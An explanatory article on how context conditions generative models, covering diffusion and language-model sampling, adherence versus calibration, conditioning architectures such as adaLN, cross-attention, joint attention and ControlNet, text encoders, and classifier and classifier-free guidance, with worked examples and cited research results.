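# Conditioning generative models on context: how side information steers the output, and how reliably

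## What does it mean to condition a generative model on context?

A generative model is a computer model that learns from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as photographs, sentences, protein structures or recordings of a robot arm. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of probability. The examples come from an unknown distribution, a neural network learns to approximate it, and generating an output means drawing a sample from the approximation. The probability of an output $x$ under the model is written $p(x)$. A model of pet photographs puts nearly all its probability on images that look like cats and dogs, and almost none on television static.

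Such a model outputs whatever sample it happens to draw. To get a particular kind of output, the user supplies side information, called the context $c$, and the model samples from the conditional distribution $p(x \mid c)$, which gives the probability of each output $x$ given that context. The context can be a class label ("tabby cat"), a written prompt, or a document that a question is about. It can also be raw measurements from a medical scanner that the model has to turn into a picture, or an instruction to a robot to put a cup on a shelf.

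Contexts differ in how much they constrain the output. A request for a poem leaves almost everything about the poem undecided, while a good scanner measurement rules out nearly every picture. Even the scanner measurement leaves a distribution over pictures, because several slightly different ones fit it.

For example, given the context "a roll of a fair die", the conditional distribution assigns probability 1/6 to each face. Given "a roll above three", it assigns 1/3 to each of four, five and six.

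### Diffusion models

Most generative AI models are either language models, which produce text and code, or diffusion models, which produce images, audio and video (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

A diffusion model generates by removing noise. Training starts from the other end: a program takes a clean example $x_0$ and adds random Gaussian noise in small steps, perhaps a thousand of them, until nothing of the original remains. This part involves no learning. Sums of Gaussian noise are themselves Gaussian, so the program can jump straight to any step $t$:

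$$x_t = a_t\, x_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard noise, $a_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows, and $\sigma_t$ rises from near 0 to near 1. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and is trained to predict $\epsilon$ by minimizing the squared error. Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the clean example, since the noise can be subtracted from $x_t$, so such a network is called a denoiser.

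The same prediction yields the score, the direction in which a small change would make the noisy sample more probable (formally, the gradient of the log-probability). Aboulalaâ shows that, for a known clean example, the score is $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. The score is convenient because it can be computed without the probability of an image. Computing that probability would require making the probabilities of all possible images add up to one, which is infeasible with millions of pixels.

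The program generates an image by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly estimating the noise with the network and removing a little of it. In a conditional model, the network also receives $c$ at every step. A different prompt therefore produces a different image even from the same starting noise. Changing only the starting noise gives another sample for the same prompt.

Samplers can be random or deterministic. At each step, a random sampler moves the sample along the score and then adds a small amount of fresh noise. Lai and colleagues explain that the score moves the sample towards probable regions while the noise keeps it exploring, and that the amount of noise shrinks towards the end. A deterministic sampler follows a differential equation that puts half as much weight on the score and adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same output.

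Individual samples take different paths under the two methods, but the distribution of samples at every noise level is the same if the score is exact and the steps are small enough. A deterministic sampler can therefore still produce the full variety of $p(x \mid c)$, with all the randomness coming from the starting noise. Its practical advantage is speed. *Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which the number of sampling steps falls from 1000 to 10. With an imperfect network and so few steps, the distributions match only approximately.

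### Language models

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. For the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, some tens of thousands of them. The probability of a whole output is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The prompt, including any document the user pastes in, is the earlier part of the sequence. Each new token joins the context for the next one, so an early token conditions everything after it.

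Aboulalaâ objects to the common description of a language model as predicting "the next best word". The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and choosing one is a separate step. Drawing each token according to its probability gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts. Always choosing the most probable token gives the same text every time, and that text is usually improbable. If the top token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, the resulting sequence has a probability of about 1 in 2,900.

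Most deployed systems adjust the model's distribution before sampling from it. They may cut off the least likely tokens, and they may apply a temperature, which sharpens the distribution below 1 and flattens it above 1. These adjustments guard against an improbable token derailing the text, but they also change how often the other tokens appear. For example, if a model gives a six probability 0.25 and every other face of a die 0.15, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces a six about 36% of the time.

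### Why paired examples teach the conditional distribution

Developers train a conditional model on pairs $(x, c)$, such as an image with its caption, a picture with its scanner reading, or a robot's movements with the instruction behind them. Because of the penalties used in training, this should produce the conditional distribution itself rather than some loose association between captions and pictures.

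For a language model, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose one context occurs a hundred times in the training text, followed by "tea" 70 times and "coffee" 30 times. A model that gives "tea" probability 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.76. Giving "tea" 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 lowers the average to 0.61, the minimum. The best predictor thus gives each next token a probability equal to its conditional frequency. Statisticians call this penalty strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its average.

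Diffusion models are trained to minimize squared error, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean. So the best denoiser, given a noisy input and a context, outputs a weighted average of the clean training examples with that context. Examples that are more likely to become that noisy input when noise is added get more weight.

For the die, sampling starts from pure noise, where the best estimate of a fair roll is 3.5, which is on no face. Given "a roll above three", the best estimate is 5. Once the noise has shrunk to a standard deviation of 1 (with no rescaling of the roll), if the noisy value is 3.0, the weighted average of the faces is 3.01 without the context and 4.21 with it. That difference is the context's contribution to this step, and guidance, the usual way of strengthening a context, amplifies it. As the noise shrinks further, the weights concentrate on a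 single face. The samples do not all end at the average, because each step moves only part of the way and the network then makes a new estimate.

The average also fixes the conditional score. *Drift Estimation for Stochastic Differential Equations with Denoising Diffusion Models* (2026) has the formula, which in the notation above is

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) = \frac{a_t\, \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t, c] - x_t}{\sigma_t^2}$$

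The network receives $c$, but its training target, the noise in one particular example, does not depend on $c$. Researchers used this recipe successfully before anyone had justified it. *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Batzolis, Stanczuk and colleagues, 2021) proves that training against this target has the same minimiser as training directly against the conditional score, which nobody can compute. The network's output depends on the context because its best prediction for each $c$ is an average over the examples paired with that $c$. The paper also shows that, under technical assumptions, the estimate converges to the true conditional score as the number of training samples grows without limit.

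Real training sets are finite, and *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a finite set of pairs defines the distribution for a context as an equal-weight mixture of the training cases with exactly that context. For a context outside the set, the distribution is undefined. Most long captions occur once, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would always generate the one training image paired with such a caption.

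Useful models avoid this because their fit is imperfect and because networks treat similar contexts similarly. Aboulalaâ describes the same transfer in language models, which give nearby internal representations to contexts with similar continuations. The convergence theorem concerns unlimited data, so the quality of the result for a new prompt has to be tested.

Developers can also impose a condition on a finished model while it samples. Bayes' rule splits the conditional score in two:

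$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

An unconditional diffusion model provides the first term on the right. The other term requires a separate estimate of how well a half-denoised sample fits the context. Batzolis and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison because nobody had yet developed suitable models for estimating fit in their image tasks. The original model needs no retraining or paired data, but the samples are only as good as the estimate of fit, which has to work on blurry intermediate states as well as finished outputs.

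### Adherence and calibration

However the context enters the model, one could want two things from the samples. Adherence means that a single sample matches what the context specifies, and calibration means that many samples for the same context follow the true conditional distribution.

A model that always draws a six when a user requests a rolled die adheres every time, since a six is a legitimate roll, but it is about as badly calibrated as a die can be. A model that draws a seven once in a hundred tries, and otherwise draws the six faces equally often, adheres only 99% of the time. But its largest error in the probability of any event is 0.01, compared with 5/6 for the model that always draws a six.

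Inspecting outputs one at a time would not reveal what is wrong with the always-six model. *Intern-Decision* (2026), a paper on a decision-making model, applies the principle in a test set that includes a fair die: "Selecting one plausible face does not establish a correct predictive distribution." The test compares the model's probabilities with exact fractions from a worked derivation.

Language models fail in this way. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for single draws from 15 standard distributions, with a thousand separate requests for each distribution. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the other passed on one. In ordinary writing tasks, too, the models made choices that were acceptable individually but in the wrong proportions. When the instructions called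 for seven coat colours in equal shares, Llama-3.3 gave 96% of its characters green coats. GPT-OSS-120B, told to spread the correct answers to multiple-choice questions evenly over four positions, put 54.6% of them at C.

This seems to conflict with the argument that training pushes a language model towards the true conditional frequencies. Part of the explanation is that "true" can refer either to the frequencies in human text or to those of a fair random draw. Training rewards a match with human text, and people who pick a "random" number from one to ten favour seven. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o may answer seven more than 60% of the time. A model could copy human habits faithfully and still not pick numbers uniformly.

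Later training also narrows the distribution, because developers reward the responses that people prefer, which concentrates probability on a few of them. Hu and colleagues also point to a gap between a model's descriptions and its behaviour. If the prompt gives a coin a 0.7 chance of heads, the model outputs 0.7 when asked for that chance, but the probabilities it assigns to the next flip do not match.

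A perfectly calibrated model always follows the condition if the true distribution never violates it. When calibration is measured against the training data, however, the data may contain violations. If 5% of the training images captioned "red car" show blue cars, a model that reproduces the data distribution exactly will draw a blue car for that caption 5% of the time.

The word "calibration" also has a related meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Forecasters call a predictor calibrated when the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and researchers apply the same standard to a language model's confidence in its answers. Aboulalaâ warns that a model may estimate next-token probabilities very well and still give a high probability to a false statement, because false statements can be common continuations.

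How much the spread matters depends on the use. A model that always gives the same good translation is enough for someone who wants only one. But a doctor who compares several reconstructions of a scan to see which details are uncertain needs the outputs to vary, as does a researcher who uses a model to simulate a population's answers to a survey.

Training can improve poor spread in language models' outputs. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes learning which outputs are valid from learning how much probability each should get. In its experiments, models trained on synthetic prompts that called for draws from mathematical distributions became better at sampling from distributions outside the training set, including ones in natural language.

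## How does the context get into the network?

The denoiser in a conditional diffusion model receives the context at every step, and the best way to feed it in depends mostly on the context's shape. A class label is one item that applies to the whole picture, a prompt is a sequence of words that may each matter to only part of it, and a depth map has a value for every location. Each has its own route into the network, and most image models combine at least two.

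Nearly all large image and video models denoise a compressed version of the picture, according to *Generative Models*. A separate network, the autoencoder, turns the picture into a small grid of numbers called a latent, and later turns the denoised latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Early denoisers were mostly U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the grid in stages and then enlarge it again. Most newer ones are transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small square patches and converts each into a token, here a list of about a thousand numbers.

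### Joining an image to the noisy input

The most direct way to give the network the context is to stack it on the noisy latent as extra channels. If the context is a photograph that the autoencoder has compressed to the same grid, the network's first layer receives eight numbers per cell instead of four. The rest of the network stays the same, and it learns to use the extra four by training on pairs of contexts and outputs.

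Feeding the context in alongside the noisy picture works well when the two have the same layout, because the network receives the top-left corner of the context together with the top-left corner of the picture. The context might be a small picture to enlarge, a photograph with a hole to fill, or a map that labels each region as road, sky or building. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) found that their network could produce coherent pictures of about 1024 × 1024 pixels on tasks like these.

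Image editing often uses the same route, with the photograph as the extra input and the instruction as the prompt. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, describes a two-billion-parameter model trained this way on editing, colouring and deblurring tasks. The model learned to change the lettering in a photograph, although its training data contained no such tasks. An editing model built on the older SDXL, a U-Net, did not learn this from the same data.

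A prompt cannot be fed in this way because its words have no natural place on a grid. Models with several kinds of context therefore combine methods. *Learning from Rendering* (2025), on generating scenes of extreme rain for testing self-driving cars, joins a partly masked photograph to the noisy latent and feeds in the rain layer through cross-attention.

### Adaptive layer normalisation

A class label or the noise level $t$ fits into a single vector. Layer normalisation, which transformers already use, is a convenient place to apply that vector. It brings each token's numbers to a standard mean and spread, and is ordinarily followed by a scale and shift that are the same for every input. In adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN), a small network computes the scale and shift from the context.

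Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, introduced the Diffusion Transformer (DiT) and a variant of this layer called adaLN-Zero, which adds a gate. For a token $h$ and an operation $F$ inside the network, either attention or a small feed-forward network, the update is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \odot F(\gamma \odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta)$$

where LN is the normalisation and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The scale $\gamma$, the shift $\beta$ and the gate $\alpha$ all come from the sum of two vectors, one for the noise level and one for the label. Suppose one of the token's normalised numbers is 0.5. If the label "tabby cat" leads to a scale of 2 and a shift of 0.1, the operation receives 1.1. If "goldfish" leads to a scale of 0.4 and a shift of −0.3, it receives −0.1. The same noisy patch then leads to a different noise prediction.

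Each block's gate starts at zero, so at first every block passes its input through unchanged. Training then moves the gates away from zero to the extent that this reduces the error. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that networks train faster when they start this way.

Every token gets the same scale, shift and gate, which works for "tabby cat" but poorly expresses "a cat to the left of a dog". Some developers also condition on facts about each training image, such as its original size, so that they can train on small images without teaching the model to produce blurry ones. In *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models*, Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) found that when the size vector was added to the other conditioning vectors, changing only the requested size also changed what the picture showed.

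To fix this, they faded in the size signal, from zero in the early steps, when the composition forms, to full strength in the later steps, when the detail appears. When they generated groups of pictures changing only the requested size, the average perceptual difference between the pictures fell from 0.33 to 0.04. They also took the class label out of the sum and fed it through the attention layers.

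Telling the network how a training image was altered can also help when the caption no longer matches it. Developers often mirror training images to get more data, but a caption about a teddy bear with a bat in its right arm is wrong for the mirrored picture. When Berrada and colleagues added a flag for mirroring, the average scores rose only slightly, but their sample pictures followed left and right more reliably.

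### Cross-attention

Rombach and colleagues brought text into the U-Net through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on different words. First a text encoder, usually a network trained beforehand on other tasks, turns the prompt into one vector per token. The layer then computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices produce the queries $Q$ from the picture, one for each location, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text, one of each for every token. The product $QK^\top$ gives every location a score for every token, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the location's total, so each location's weights are positive and add up to one.

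For example, suppose the prompt is "red cube" and an image patch's scores, after the division, are 2 for "red" and 0 for "cube". Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weight on "red" is $7.39 / 8.39 \approx 0.88$ and the weight on "cube" is 0.12. The patch's update is 0.88 times the value vector for "red" plus 0.12 times the one for "cube". If those vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer would add (0.88, 0.12) to the patch's features. Another patch, perhaps on an edge of the cube, might have the scores reversed, which would put the 0.88 weight on "cube".

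The matrices learn useful scores because these make the noise prediction more accurate, so training needs no labels matching words to patches. A real network has many such layers, each with several sets of matrices working in parallel, and runs all of them at every denoising step.

The weights add up to one, so irrelevant positions take a share too. Berrada and colleagues point out that common text encoders output a fixed number of positions, usually 77, and that short prompts leave the rest as zeros, which the attention layer can still attend to. A zero vector scores 0 with any query, and a score of 0 still gets some weight. In the example, 75 empty positions would cut the weight on "red" from 88% to about 9% and together take 90%. A trained network can compensate with larger scores, but the padding still does some harm. When Berrada and colleagues filled the empty positions with slightly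 noisy copies of the prompt's own tokens, both image quality and the match between picture and text improved. The gains were modest, with the score on a standard measure of the match rising from 26.25 to 26.60.

### Joint attention

Cross-attention gives every layer the same text vectors from the encoder. Esser and colleagues argued against this and built a network that updates the text representation along with the image. Their multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT) puts the text and image tokens into one sequence, in which every token attends to all the others. It concatenates the text and image keys and values, $K = [K_t; K_v]$ and $V = [V_t; V_v]$, where $t$ marks text and $v$ marks the image.

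*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) divides the resulting table of attention weights into four blocks: text drawing on text, text on image, image on text, and image on image. The prompt acts on the picture through the image-on-text block, which does the job of cross-attention. The text-on-image block, which is new, lets the representation of "cube" take in what the half-denoised picture already contains before the next layer uses that representation.

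Words and image patches are different kinds of data, so Esser and colleagues gave each its own set of weights and combined them only in the attention step. Developers now call this a dual-stream block. A single-stream block uses one set of weights for both.

Sharing one softmax between text and image tokens can weaken the prompt's influence. In Stable Diffusion 3, a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens, against 154 positions for the text. If every score were equal, an image patch would take less than 4% of its update from the prompt. Training can raise the scores for text, but perhaps not always by enough, and video models have far more image tokens. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) reports that the middle single-stream layers of its model put consistently less weight on text than on video, and less weight on text than the dual-stream layers do. The paper also reports weaker prompt-following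 in the output. The model therefore adds a small cross-attention layer to each single-stream block, with a softmax that covers only the text.

A transformer also needs a code for each token's position, but words have no position in the image. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) notes that in one common scheme, some text tokens get codes that look just like those of a row of image patches, and the network has trouble telling the two apart. Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, instead places the words along the diagonal of the image grid.

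### ControlNet

A user can describe a figure's pose at length and still not get it. *Text2Thermal* (2026), a paper on generating thermal-camera images, notes that text specifies the content of a scene but not its spatial layout. A pose skeleton or an edge map does specify layout. Feeding such a map in alongside the usual input would mean retraining the model on paired data, which are scarce. In *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) put the largest datasets for particular conditions at about 100,000 images, 50,000 times smaller than the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Training the whole model further on so few examples could make it memorise them and lose much of what it had learned.

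Their method, ControlNet, locks the original network and trains a copy of part of it beside the original. For one block $F$ with locked weights $\Theta$, and a copy of it with trainable weights $\Theta_c$, the output is

$$y = F(x; \Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c); \Theta_c)\big)$$

where $x$ is the block's usual input and $c$ is the map, which a small encoder has shrunk to the size of the latent. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are "zero convolutions", layers that multiply and shift their input by learned numbers which all start at zero. At the first training step the whole second term is therefore zero, and the network behaves exactly like the original. Random numbers there would have added noise to features that took billions of images to learn.

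A layer whose weights start at zero can still learn. If a weight $w$ multiplies a feature $h$, the gradient for $w$ is proportional to $h$, which is not zero because the copy is a working network that also receives $x$. So $w$ changes at the first step. The copy and $Z_1$ begin to change one step later, because their gradients are proportional to $w$. The gate in adaLN-Zero starts learning the same way.

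In Stable Diffusion, the copy covers the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block of the U-Net. Training with the copy takes about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training Stable Diffusion alone. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the prompts with empty text during training so that the copy had to learn to recognise objects from the map alone.

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that the model learns to follow the map abruptly, within a few steps, usually before step 10,000. It produces good pictures throughout training because the locked network does, so a developer who stopped at step 5,000 and judged only by how the pictures looked could easily miss that the map had no effect yet.

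Users ranked ControlNet against other ways of generating pictures from sketches, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 was best. It averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for faithfulness to the sketch. For an earlier method that uses the sketch to steer sampling, doubling the steering strength raised faithfulness from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered quality from 3.21 to 2.52.

### Context tokens in a language model

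A language model's prompt is the earlier part of the sequence, so the network reads it by self-attention and needs no extra layers for context. Self-attention uses the same formula as cross-attention, except that the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. A mask blocks later tokens, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

A prompt might read "Anna's cat is called Miso and her dog is called Rex. The cat's name is". In a well-trained model, some layers give "Miso" a high score at the last position, and its value vector raises the probability of "Miso" as the next token. If "Pepper" replaces "Miso" in the prompt, the same weights raise the probability of "Pepper" instead.

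Anything that a network can turn into tokens can enter this way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that takes pictures and text, does this with images. A vision network turns the picture into patch vectors, a small connecting network adapts these to the language model, and the results go into the sequence like word embeddings. The developers trained the vision network first, then all three parts together on questions about images.

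This route therefore works for documents, instructions, examples and pictures, as long as they fit in the model's maximum sequence length. It gives the model access to the context, but the model may still follow what it learned in training when the two conflict.

### Which route works best?

Peebles and Xie ran the first careful comparison for diffusion transformers. They trained four versions of their largest model on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, conditioned only on the class label and the noise level. One version appended the label and noise level to the image tokens as two extra tokens, much as in a language model. Another used cross-attention to those two tokens. The other two used adaLN, one with the zero gate and one without.

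They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as an image-recognition network represents them. A lower FID is better. AdaLN-Zero had the lowest FID throughout training, and after 400,000 steps its FID was nearly half that of the extra-token version. Both adaLN versions also needed the fewest arithmetic operations per pass through the network, at 118.6 billion, against 119.4 billion for the extra tokens and 137.6 billion for cross-attention.

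That 2022 result is weak evidence about text. The cross-attention layer had only two tokens, one of them the noise level, so its ability to send different words to different patches was useless. FID also scores a whole collection of pictures, so a model can do well on it even when some pictures show the wrong class.

The ranking of conditioning methods did not hold up even for class labels. Berrada and colleagues retrained five published architectures under the same conditions and fed the class label into a DiT through either attention or layer normalisation. Attention gave the better FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, 1.71 against 1.95. But it was less stable, and training failed at 512 × 512, where the layer-normalisation version reached 2.85. Cross-attention in a DiT had needed extra normalisation of the queries and keys to train at all.

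The MMDiT came first or second in every setting, but for text this was guaranteed, because only it and the older U-Net trained successfully on captioned images. The MMDiT had the better FID at both sizes. The U-Net matched its prompts slightly better at 256 pixels, scoring 25.36 against 24.78, while the MMDiT was ahead at 512 pixels, 26.01 to 24.79. Esser and colleagues had found a clearer ranking on captioned images, where their MMDiT beat a DiT with cross-attention, which beat a DiT with all tokens in one sequence and one set of weights.

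Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent test in *i1*. They ran more than 300 controlled experiments before training an open model of the same name. They compared the three ways current models take in text, and varied the adapter, the small network that converts the text encoder's output into vectors the image network can use. In the table, the first score measures how well a model follows detailed prompts (DPG-Bench), and the second measures how well it renders long passages of text in an image (LongText-Bench). Higher is better on both.

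| Route for the text | Parameters, small adapter | Scores, small adapter | Scores, larger adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 0.89 billion | 84.66 / 0.211 | 86.33 / 0.414 |
| Single-stream joint attention | 0.82 billion | 85.89 / 0.293 | 87.64 / 0.472 |
| Dual-stream joint attention | 1.24 billion | 86.82 / 0.439 | 87.67 / 0.576 |

Dual-stream attention did best with either adapter. Its network was also the largest, but it kept its lead when Zeng and colleagues trained each type at several sizes and compared quality for a given number of parameters. The adapter mattered about as much as how the context entered the network. Adding 17 million parameters to the adapter, about 2% of the network, nearly doubled the cross-attention model's score for writing, bringing it close to the dual-stream model's score with a small adapter.

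They also found that adaLN contributed little once text entered through attention. Removing it cut the cross-attention model's parameters by about a quarter. Scores rose with the small adapter and changed little or fell slightly with the larger one. This is consistent with Peebles and Xie's finding, because their adaLN layers carried the only information about what to draw. The i1 model has no adaLN, even for the noise level.

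Joint attention is now the usual choice for text, though some current models still use cross-attention. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) lists joint attention and adaLN-Zero blocks as the standard parts of modern image models. FLUX, a family of open models from Black Forest Labs, uses both dual-stream and single-stream blocks, as *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) describes. *SeFi-Image* (2026) follows the design of the later FLUX.2, which puts the dual-stream blocks before the single-stream blocks. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen's newer image model processes text and image in a single stream.

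### What is lost before the network sees it

None of these routes can deliver information that the text encoder has dropped. Stable Diffusion's first versions used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which accepts at most 77 tokens and loses the rest of a longer prompt. One LongText-Bench prompt, for the screen of a habit-tracking app, has 170 words. At one token per word or more, CLIP would cut off at least 93 of them, and the picture could include their content only by luck, even if the prompt's influence were strengthened later.

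A pooled vector can lose word order. Many models summarise the whole prompt in one vector and feed it through adaLN with the noise level. Zeng and colleagues average the token vectors, which gives the same result in any order. If each word had a fixed vector, "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" would have identical averages. Real encoders adjust each word's vector to its neighbours, so traces of the order can survive, but averaging mixes them together.

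Esser and colleagues take their pooled vector from two CLIP models. They state that pooling keeps only coarse information, so they also feed in the full sequence of token vectors. The pooled vector has 2,048 numbers and the sequence about 470,000. Zeng and colleagues found that their model with cross-attention and the small adapter improved when they removed the pooled vector, so that adaLN received only the noise level. Its writing score rose from 0.211 to 0.391. With the larger adapter, removing the vector made little difference.

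Encoders have improved since CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 added T5, a text-to-text language model, although it also supplied only 77 positions in the paper's experiments. Esser and colleagues tested T5's contribution by asking people to compare images generated with and without it. People preferred the version without T5 in 50% of comparisons for visual quality, 46% for following the prompt and 38% for rendering written text. CLIP was nearly enough for most prompts, but T5 mattered for long descriptions and lettering.

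Many newer systems use a full language model, or one that also handles images, as the encoder. SeFi-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 both use Qwen3-VL. Zeng and colleagues found that a text encoder with two billion parameters did at least as well as a nine-billion-parameter model from the same family, and that T5-style encoders beat both CLIP-style models and ordinary language models.

Combining several encoders also helped. One experiment tested whether the second encoder supplied new information by giving the network two identical copies of one encoder's output. With a separate small adapter for each copy, the writing score rose from 0.211 to 0.309, about as much as from adding a different encoder. With one adapter shared by both copies, it reached only 0.225. The second copy contained no new information about the prompt, so most of the gain must have come from converting the encoder's output into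 a form the image network could use.

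## What does turning up the guidance do to the samples?

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that text-to-image models tend to produce incoherent pictures that stray from the prompt when they sample directly from their learned $p(x \mid c)$. This happens even with large models, for reasons that remain unclear. Nearly all of these systems therefore use guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the context makes to the prediction at each denoising step. When the guidance scale $w$ is 0, the sampler ignores the context. At 1 it samples directly from the conditional model, and above 1 it exaggerates the context's effect.

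Turning up the guidance scale generally improves adherence and harms calibration. Each picture becomes a clearer example of what the user asked for, and the pictures become more alike.

### Classifier guidance

The first version of guidance came from the split of the conditional score by Bayes' rule. The gradient of $\log p(c \mid x_t)$ is the context's contribution, so the obvious way to strengthen the context is to multiply that part by $w$:

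$$s_w(x_t, c) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + w\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

A classifier gives $p(c \mid x_t)$, such as the probability that a noisy picture shows a goldfish. The gradient of this probability with respect to the picture gives the small change to each pixel that would raise it fastest. At $w = 1$, with an exact classifier, the formula gives the true conditional score.

With a larger $w$, the formula is the score of a sharper distribution:

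$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^w \propto p(x \mid c)^w\, p(x)^{1-w}$$

Suppose two pictures are equally probable without context, and the classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. At $w = 1$ the first picture is 1.5 times as probable as the second. At $w = 3$ it is about 3.4 times as probable, so ambiguous pictures of goldfish become rarer.

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced this method in 2021. Other kinds of generative model could already trade variety for quality, but simple ways of doing this in a diffusion model, such as scaling up the whole score or adding less noise during sampling, made the pictures blurry. In theory, guiding a model that already receives the class label gives the same result as guiding an unconditional one with a strength one unit higher, but Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results with the conditional model.

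The sampler uses only the classifier's gradient, and a classifier can predict label probabilities almost perfectly while its gradient is badly wrong. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove this in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* and demonstrate it in a simulation. The simulated data had 50 dimensions and two labels, with the true probability of one label varying smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8. They added a fine ripple of height $1/n$ and frequency $n$ to part of that probability curve. As $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000, the error in the predicted probabilities fell about ten-thousandfold, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34 because the lower, faster ripples were just as steep. With ripples of height $1/\sqrt{n}$, the predictions still improved tenfold, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

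Making the classifier smooth limits the error in its gradient. If the classifier is as smooth as the true label probabilities and its prediction error is $\varepsilon^2$, its gradient error is at most about $d\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sahu and colleagues caution that typical deep networks may not meet all their conditions, so the theorem is mainly a reason to choose classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy.

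Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, guided samples with a nonlinear classifier and then a linear one, keeping the diffusion model, the starting noise and everything else fixed. Their data formed two narrow clusters on a line, at −1 and 1, one for each label. The two classifiers produced completely different sampling paths. At $w = 1$, the linear classifier sent a good part of one class's samples to the other class's cluster. Raising $w$ pushed the paths further from the classifier's decision boundary, which helps only if the boundary is in the right place.

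The split by Bayes' rule assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples receive noise in the same way. Zhao and Schwing also doubt this assumption, and therefore the split, but the assumption is safe because the program that adds the noise never uses the label. The discrepancies they measured more likely come from imperfectly trained networks.

### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier guidance also has a practical drawback. Developers have to train an extra network on noisy pictures, because an ordinary classifier has learned only from clean ones. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. By Bayes' rule, its gradient is the difference between two scores that a diffusion model can learn:

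$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

Putting this into the guided score gives $w$ times the conditional score plus $(1 - w)$ times the unconditional one. Since the score is the predicted noise multiplied by $-1/\sigma_t$, the same combination works for the noise predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\, \epsilon(x_t, c) + (1 - w)\, \epsilon(x_t)$$

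One network can make both predictions. During training, the program replaces the context with a special "no context" token in a random 10% or 20% of examples, so the network also learns to denoise without a context. The sampler runs the network twice at every step, once with the context and once without. Ho and Salimans found that dropping the context in 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, while dropping it in half of them gave worse results.

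In the earlier die example, the estimates for a noisy value of 3.0 were 3.01 without the context and 4.21 with it. At $w = 3$ the guided estimate is $3 \times 4.21 - 2 \times 3.01 = 6.61$, which is higher than any face of the die. Guidance can therefore push estimates to where there are no data. Something similar happens in image models, where strong guidance tends to produce oversaturated colours.

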